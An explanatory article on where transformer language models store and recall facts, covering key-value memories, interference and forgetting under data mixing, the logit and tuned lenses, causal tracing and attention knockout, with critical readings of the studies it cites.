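# Where language models store facts across their layers, and how training data mixing changes it

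## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "Paris". That answer must come from the model's weights, because the prompt does not contain the word "Paris" and the program has no table of countries and capitals. The weights are adjustable numbers, billions of them in the larger models. After each batch of predictions, training changes them slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable.

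Some researchers examine a trained model to find the parts that a fact depends on. Others vary the wording, format or proportions of the training data, then check which facts the model can recall and whether later training destroys them. Both groups usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a fact as a mapping from a subject and a relation to one answer, so that (George Washington, birth year) maps to 1732. They leave out relations with many right answers, such as (France, city). A triple also leaves out the wording that a model trains on. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has its capital in Paris" state the same triple in different sequences of tokens.

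Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. In this stage, the model predicts the next token across a huge, general collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, narrower set, such as questions with answers. In one experiment from *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 10 million.

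### One prompt, layer by layer

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, here "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, a step called embedding. At this point "France" has the same vector as in any other sentence, apart from information about its position.

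The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to take apart, has 12 of them, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the vector that came in:

x_out = x_in + a + m

Here a is the output of attention and m is the output of the feed-forward part. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Since layers add to it, what an early layer contributes can stay available to all later ones.

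Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to that position. In "The capital of France is", the position of "France" can therefore receive information from "capital" but not from "is".

The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as combining what attention has brought in, as when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" are joined to represent one landmark, and adding associated information from the weights.

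After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, "is", to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" therefore has to get the highest score at the position of "is", but the word that determines the answer is one position earlier. Only attention can move information from that word to the final position.

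Accounts differ on what attention carries to the last position. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced prompts of this kind through GPT-2 small, using 15 phrasings and 15 countries. Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10 (numbered 0 to 11), copy the country, such as "France", to the last position. A feed-forward layer deep in the network then pushes the vector there towards the capital, "Paris".

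*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a different order for a deeper model. Early feed-forward layers, especially layer 0, build up the vector at "France", then later heads extract "Paris" from it and move that to a later position. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Lv and colleagues also found that their layer-9 head can do some of the conversion from country to capital itself. When they applied the head's weights directly to a country's embedding, the output included some capital cities.

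### Three meanings of "where"

The question "where does the model keep the capital of France?" runs together at least three others:

- Which weights hold the fact? This is the question of storage: the weights that changed when the model learned the fact, and on which recalling it depends.
- At which layer and token position does the fact enter the activations? Activations are the temporary vectors that the model computes for one prompt, and they vanish afterwards.
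- At which layer can an observer read the answer as a word?

Each needs its own kind of experiment, and the answers need not agree.

The direct way to test which weights a fact depends on is to remove some and measure how accuracy changes. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of feed-forward neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one question format. In a 7-billion-parameter model, using facts about countries' official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. An open question and a multiple-choice question about the same fact thus depend partly on different weights. Because the search rewarded sets that left everything else intact, the result shows that some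 weights are specific to a fact and format, but it does not rule out others that every format shares.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's activation vector at one layer and passed that copy to all later layers at the subject's position. They looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the model still gave the right answer. Over 2,000 prompts per model, that layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They take this as the point where the object has become available.

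That reading seems a little strong. Freezing the subject's position still lets the later layers run at every other position. An early vector that only identified France well would also pass the test if layers at the last position then turned "France" into "Paris", as in Lv and colleagues' account. The test does show that the subject's own position needs no more processing after that layer. Hochman and colleagues also found that the subject usually has to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them, and they call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading".

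The answer tends to become readable late in the model. Lv and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each intermediate layer, and saw the country become noticeable at layer 9 of GPT-2 small and the capital overtake it at layer 10, the second-last layer. Hochman and colleagues studied different models and a different token position, so the layer numbers are not directly comparable. A late reading also does not prove that the fact is stored late, because a vector can carry information for many layers in a form that the output step does not yet turn into the right word.

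### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The best-known account of storage comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple function between them. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector x is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

They call each row of K a key and each row of V a value. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) The layer takes the dot product of x with every key, which measures how well the input matches that key. The function f discards the poor matches, commonly by replacing negative numbers with zero. The layer then multiplies each value by the strength of its key's match, sums the results, and adds the sum to the residual stream. In an idealised case, one key would match a vector that combines "France" with "capital",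 and its value would point towards "Paris".

Geva and colleagues examined what real keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys and, for each, collected the 25 sentence openings from the training data that matched it best. Graduate students read these openings and found at least one repeated pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were mostly topics, such as television shows.

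The values were harder to interpret. From layer 11 upwards, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next word in the example that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero.

These are patterns in text, and Geva and colleagues did not test whether particular pairs store particular triples. Their other measurements make it unlikely that the layers store one fact per pair. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every value in it. If feed-forward layers do store facts, they probably spread each one over many pairs.

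Facts do not have to be stored in feed-forward layers. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which makes them a natural place to look, but *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists storage in attention as a competing hypothesis. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either place, as long as the part storing them has enough parameters.

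Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a third possibility in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, based on small one-layer models they trained on made-up facts. In these models, the subject's embedding held the answers for all of its relations, and the feed-forward layer only selected the answer for the relation in the prompt. When they froze the feed-forward layer and replaced the subject embeddings with ones for entirely new facts, the layer handled the new facts correctly, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. It is much less clear whether large pretrained models work this way.

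### Interference, forgetting and data mixing

Similar keys can interfere with recall, even when a memory holds only two facts. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the simplest case, a memory that is a single matrix W with no function f. Adding the matrix vkᵀ to W stores a fact with key k and value v, and multiplying W by k recalls it.

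Let k₁ stand for "capital of France" and v₁ for "Paris", and let k₂ stand for "capital of Italy" and v₂ for "Rome". Both keys have length 1, and since the two requests are similar, their dot product is 0.6. The memory is W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, and asking for fact 1 gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) = v₁ + 0.6v₂

The answer is "Paris" with a good deal of "Rome" mixed in. If the keys were perpendicular, their dot product would be zero and v₁ would come back alone. When one stored item distorts the recall of another, this is called interference. Some interference is harmless, because the right token only has to score highest. Here "Paris" still does, with a weight of 1 against 0.6 for "Rome" (assuming that v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and equally long). Interference is also hard to avoid, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular keys, and *Weight-Space Programming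 Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes the keys of trained transformers as dense and overlapping.

Learning the facts one after the other makes the interference worse. Suppose that training first stores only fact 1, so that W = v₁k₁ᵀ, and then continues on fact 2 alone until the memory returns exactly v₂ for k₂. Before the second stage, k₂ returns 0.6v₁. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore adds (v₂ − 0.6v₁)k₂ᵀ to correct the error. Now k₁ returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, so "Paris" scores only slightly higher than "Rome". If the dot product of k₁ and k₂ were 0.8, the result would be 0.36v₁ + 0.8v₂, and the memory would return "Rome" for France, even though the second stage never mentioned France.

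Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on learned facts after further training on other data. When the loss is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, a term that the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) credits to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). Marek and colleagues define forgetting more broadly, as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data.

Training could have avoided the loss in the example by alternating between the two facts. Whenever the two keys point in different directions, some matrix returns both answers exactly, and training can find it this way. Each correction to one fact introduces an error in the other, but with a dot product of 0.6, the new error is only 0.6 times the size of the one just removed, so the errors shrink towards zero. The same remedy works in a real model, although the exact numbers differ because the model has many layers and its keys shift during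 training.

Data mixing means training on two or more kinds of data together instead of one after the other, and the mixing ratio is the share that comes from one named source. Replay is a form of mixing that adds some earlier training examples to later training. The model can also generate the replayed examples itself. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed in practice examples that the model had generated before each new task. For facts, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a small share of replayed data substantially reduces how much the model forgets.

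Mixing training data cannot increase a model's capacity. In the two-fact example, if each key has only two components, a third key is always a combination of the first two, and in general no matrix can return all three values exactly. Large models have a similar limit on how many facts they can store. Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained close to its limit could learn new material only by losing old material, even with replay.

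## Reading answers from intermediate layers

The logit lens, which Lv and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020). In that post, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output step to its earlier layers and found that many of the results made sense. The name refers to the logits, the scores that go into softmax. For "The capital of France is", the procedure is:

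1. Take the residual stream at the last position, "is", after layer ℓ. Call this vector h_ℓ.
2. Normalise it, which means rescaling it as the model does before its output step.
3. Multiply it by the output matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and note the rank of "Paris".

As a formula:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ)·W_U

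The model's output also includes what the remaining layers add to h_ℓ. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those later additions to zero. The lens gives the ranking that the model would produce if it stopped at layer ℓ.

### An answer rising through the ranks

Suppose a made-up model has four layers, a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its output matrix has the column (2, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 0) for "city", (0, 2, −1) for "Rome" and (0, 2, 1) for "Paris". A token's score is the dot product of its column with the residual stream. The example omits normalisation because dividing the residual stream by its length would change all four scores by the same factor and keep their ranks the same.

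| After layer | Residual stream | "the" | "city" | "Rome" | "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (4, 1, −1) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 3, 3) | 10 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | (5, 4, 4) | 10 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the right answer can rank thousands of places down in earlier layers. The top predictions in those layers are often wrong in an understandable way. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", nostalgebraist saw the prediction "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before it changed to "oregressive" in later layers.

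One example in that post shows that an answer can appear late under the lens even when the last layers don't store it. The text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the second time GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks poorly under the lens until the last few layers. Because the word is already in the prompt, the model had the information all along, in another form or at another position, and only converted it into a prediction at the end.

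### What the tuned lens corrects

A model's intermediate vectors don't have to be in the format that its output step expects. Suppose layer 3 of the toy model wrote its third number with the opposite sign, giving (5, 3, −3), and layer 4 switched it back. The final output would be the same, but at layer 3 the lens would give "Paris" only 3 points and rank it last, even though the vector would still contain just as much information about Paris.

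GPT-2 mostly seems to avoid this. nostalgebraist suggests that it does so because each layer only adds to the vector, and because a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. However, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gives poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

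Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's format into the one the output step uses. The constant vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. In the toy model with the reversed sign, an A that flips the third number's sign back would restore the old ranking.

To fit A and b, Belrose and colleagues ran each model on ordinary text with its weights frozen and adjusted the correction until the lens's probabilities came as close as possible to the model's final ones. The fitting uses the model's own output rather than the right answers, so it does not train the lens to supply facts that the model lacks. They also checked whether the lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most also tended to change the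 model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The tuned lens does not always improve readability. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that at the eighth layer of a 12-layer model, it raised how often the top-ranked token was the right next token from 17.0% to 24.6%. But in four of the six models in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), it slightly reduced how often the right output appeared in the top ten.

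The two lenses can give opposite results in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to the first layer of Pythia-6.9B and found that more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, rarer tokens dominated the early layers. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens here and conclude that the model starts with guesses based on word frequency.

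It seems at least as likely that the lens supplies some of those guesses. If an early vector carries little information about the next token, the best correction is a constant b that predicts common words. Gupta and colleagues tested for this bias by cutting the weight of "the" in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the model itself computes a guess.

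Anthropic researchers raise a related problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They find that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the final output when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces A_ℓ with a matrix that they measure instead of fitting to the output. This matrix records how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ alters the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The readout showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, then switched in the last few layers to the next piece of the copied sentence.

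Attempts to reproduce the advantage have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the plain logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens was already known to work well on the GPT-2 family, so the results may not conflict.

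### The first layer where the answer appears

To compare many questions, researchers reduce each readout to a single layer number. The usual measure is the first layer at which the right answer a enters the top k tokens:

L = min{ℓ : rank_ℓ(a) ≤ k}

In the toy model, "Paris" gets L = 4 for k = 1, L = 3 for k = 2 and L = 2 for k = 3. A common choice is k = 10, which *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) also uses on models trained with mixed data.

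The correct next token can rank first at one layer and lose that place later. In *Darkness Visible*, it ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens under the tuned lens, but at the end for only 39%. Some researchers therefore record when the top-ranked token stops changing. Belrose and colleagues call the number of layers this takes the prediction depth.

It also matters whether the measure tracks the model's final choice or the correct answer. The token the model finally chooses must reach first place by the last layer, so L is always defined for it. The correct answer may never reach the top ten, which leaves L undefined, and the researcher then has to decide what to record.

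### Do facts appear abruptly at the end?

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) applied the top-ten measure to models from five families, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Gao counted an answer as late if it did not enter the top ten before the final layer.

| Model | Layers | Mean first layer | Late answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
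| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% |

Gao calls this pattern late crystallization and concludes that facts stay implicit in the residual stream until they abruptly become explicit in the final layers.

The problem is that Gao sets L to the last layer both when the right answer first enters the top ten there and when it never enters the top ten at all. For Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 questions fall into this combined group, which the paper labels "final / never". The paper doesn't report the two cases separately, nor does it give a separate result for questions that the model answers correctly. The two cases would be easy to separate, because the logit lens at the last layer is the model's output.

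The result could change a great deal if answers that never appear are counted as late. For example, the correct answers to 100 questions might enter a model's top ten early in 14 cases, only at the last layer in 6, and never in 80. By this measure, 86% of the answers would be late, even though 14 of the 20 that appear do so early.

Qwen2.5-7B gets most of these questions wrong. In a multiple-choice version of the test, it gave the highest probability to the right option only 22% of the time. This makes a large "never" group plausible, but it can't provide the missing split, because the multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of the listed options, while the lens ranks one token against the whole vocabulary.

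Gao's control experiment shows the same problem. To check that lateness is specific to facts, Gao ran the measure on sentiment classification, where the model labels a text as positive or negative. Qwen2.5-7B had only 0.5% late answers, which appears to support this strongly, but Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B had 100%. Gao excludes these two models from the comparison, explaining that they cannot do the task without examples. A model that cannot do a task can therefore score 100% late, so the factual questions needed the same exclusion.

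Some of the other findings are ambiguous for the same reason. Even with k = 100, 64.7% of the answers remain late in Qwen2.5-7B. Gao presents this as a sign of robustness, but an answer the model would never give would also stay outside the top 100. Gao also finds that "logical falsehood" answers first appear at layer 22.1 on average, compared with exactly 28.0 for every history question, and infers that models reach computable answers earlier than memorised ones. But the history questions could all be in the "never" group.

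*Darkness Visible* shows how much the split can change a result. It used the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens of text to find the layer where the right token first reached the top rank. The right token never reached it in 53.0% of cases and first reached it at the last layer in 3.0%. Gao's convention would count both groups, 56% of the tokens, as late. Among the tokens that did reach the top rank, only about 6% first did so at the last layer. These percentages cover next-token predictions of every kind, so they don't carry over to facts, but the split can change results for facts in the same way.

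For facts, the closest comparison comes from Gupta and colleagues, who kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Using the tuned lens, they found that single-token answers first appeared around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, for which Gao reports a mean of 30.8, and around layer 20 in Llama3-8B. They also used different questions from Gao, so keeping only correctly answered prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that facts a model knows do not always appear abruptly at the last layer.

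Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain Gao's table either. Mistral-7B chose the right option on 20% of the multiple-choice questions, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's 22%, yet only 27% of its answers were late. Gao suggests the reason may be Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to a limited stretch of recent text, but notes that no controlled experiment has tested this. Mistral's intermediate vectors may also be closer to the format its output step takes as input.

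The tuned lens should help to settle that. For Qwen2.5-7B, Gao reports nearly the same share of late answers with the tuned lens (85.7%) as with the logit lens (85.9%), but the results match less closely for individual questions. An answer that is late under both lenses gets layer 28 from both, yet the two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of questions. So at least 11% of questions were late only under the logit lens, and about as many were late only under the tuned lens. Gao's averages also imply that answers that were not late first appeared around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens.

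One possible reason is that Gao tracks only the first token of each answer. Many TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences, so that token can be a word like "The" or "No", which a tuned lens may rank highly in early layers even if those layers don't encode the fact. Gao's lens may also fit poorly, since Gao trained it on 2,000 text samples, while Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens to train each of theirs.

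A milder version of Gao's claim holds up better. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the answers that entered the logit lens's top ten before the last layer did so at about layer 23 or 24 on average, well into the second half of either model. Lv and colleagues' result for capitals in GPT-2 small also fits this pattern.

### Why a readable answer does not locate the fact

Even a corrected count would show only the layer at which an answer becomes readable in the output vocabulary, not which weights store the fact. That layer may not be the one that contributed most to the answer.

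In the toy model, "Paris" first takes the lead at layer 4, so the measure with k = 1 selects layer 4. But layer 2 contributes the most. "Paris" is 7 points behind "the" after layer 1, and layers 2, 3 and 4 improve its position by 4, 2 and 3 points. If layer 2 had added nothing and the other layers had added the same as before, "the" would have won by 10 points to 8.

The same fact can also become readable at different layers. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to GPT-J on two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. At the last position, the signal for the unstated country peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the answer at layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the country, the country's signal had no clear peak before the answer's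 signal began to rise.

The shift is even larger for answers of several tokens. For three-token answers such as "New York City", Gupta and colleagues found that the first token appeared around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This is probably because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text, not because the model stores the end of the answer 15 layers before the beginning.

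A lens can also miss information that the model uses, or show a token that has no effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as "fundamentally correlational rather than causal". Identifying the activations an answer depends on requires an intervention, such as causal tracing, and the results can be very different from a lens's. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues' freezing test gave an average of layer 4.6, while Gao's mean first appearance is layer 29.4.

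## Changing activations to find where recall happens

Researchers can test which activations an answer depends on by changing them while the model runs. The general method, activation patching, is to run a model on two prompts, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and compare the outputs. If copying one vector from a run on "The capital of Japan is" into a run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", then that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

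### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version for facts, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle", the procedure is:

1. Clean run: give the model the prompt and save all its activations.
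2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The later layers then lack the information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Restored run: keep the noise, but put back the clean vector at one layer and one token position. The later layers then compute as usual.

Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

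Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much damage the noise does, and the indirect effect measures how much of it one restored activation repairs. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, for a total effect of 18.6 percentage points (after rounding). The strongest average indirect effects were as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

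| Restored activations | Token position | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One residual stream vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| Ten feed-forward outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 points |

A single vector at the last subject token thus repairs almost half of the damage. The strong effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the answer has to reach that position. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers at the last subject token.

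The rows aren't directly comparable, though. The vector in the first row contains everything that the layers up to 15 have added. The other rows show the effect of restoring ten layers at once, because restoring the feed-forward or attention output of a single layer had a negligible effect.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the feed-forward layers were responsible for the effect at the earlier site. They restored a vector as before, but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not make the same difference. An early vector therefore depends on the middle feed-forward layers to produce the answer.

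From this, they proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention later copies those properties to the last position. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

The averages hide a good deal of variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window of feed-forward layers separately for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Picking the best of many windows inflates the first number, but the gap is also consistent with different facts depending on different layers.

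The two sites also appear in other models. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) gave similar traces, although attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early peak was weaker in those models, so their recall seems more spread out.

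### How the noise affects the result

Noise produces embeddings that no real token has. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared it with a milder corruption that swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak nearly vanished with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

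They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and found some evidence for this on a different task. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the names preserved this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. Adding noise made the heads split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%.

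Broken mechanisms probably explain only part of the difference. A swap leaves a lot of information intact, because both prompts name a famous European building. A step that only identifies the subject as one gives the same result in both runs, so restoring it changes nothing. Noise removes that information too, so restoring the step can help. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. For example, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian finds the ones that handle the language.

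The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. When they reduced it to one standard deviation, the total effect became so small that they could hardly distinguish the indirect effects. They got similar results with other kinds of strong noise, but did not try swapping the subject in these checks.

Restoring several layers together and measuring effects by probability can also sharpen the peak. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five feed-forward layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times their effect when measured by logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score.

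These findings weaken the claim that recall is concentrated at one position in a narrow band of layers more than the claim that feed-forward layers take part. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results obtained by adding noise, and on some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than adding noise did.

### Restoring a part versus removing it

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to recover the answer. The reverse experiment puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests can give different results.

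Suppose a model answers "Paris" only if parts A and B both work. Damaging either part breaks the answer, but when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. An experimenter who only restores parts one at a time will therefore miss both. If instead either part is enough on its own, restoring one brings back the answer but damaging one does no harm, so an experimenter who only damages parts one at a time will miss both.

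Language models contain backup parts that become active when another part fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a part that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would appear to add only 3 when a researcher removes it.

This may help explain a puzzle in Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They ran causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early feed-forward layers had a large effect, as Meng and colleagues would predict. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, early attention had the larger effect, mostly in the fourth layer. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so this is evidence about only one model family. Yet holding the early attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the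 effect.

Choe and colleagues conclude that this second test failed to suppress attention properly. When they set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers in the Qwen-based models. Early attention may also be sufficient but have a backup, which would produce the same disagreement. Their test with zeros doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject, not whether the model still gave the right answer.

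### Attention knockout and the three steps of recall

Causal tracing finds vectors that can restore an answer, but it doesn't directly show when information moves from "France" to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested this with attention knockout, which sets the attention scores from the last position to the subject to minus infinity in a chosen range of layers. Softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero, so no information can pass directly between those positions in those layers. Everything else runs normally.

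The experiment used about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each of two models, the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Each block covered 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or 5 in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The method cannot rule out that some information had already moved through other positions before the block.

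Combined with further tests, this led to an account of recall in three steps.

In the first step, called enrichment, early feed-forward layers add many associations to the vector at the last subject token, before the model selects the one the prompt asks for. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the logit lens gave "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" among the top tokens for "Iron Man". By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at this position appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. This measure counts related words, so it does not show that these layers supply the particular fact the prompt asks for.

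In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last position. The vector there can then specify which kind of information to retrieve, such as a capital.

In the third step, later attention heads extract the object from the subject's vector. In GPT-2, the final answer was the top-ranked token in at least one layer's attention output for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject lowered this share to 30.2%. The heads do more than copy a finished answer, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position.

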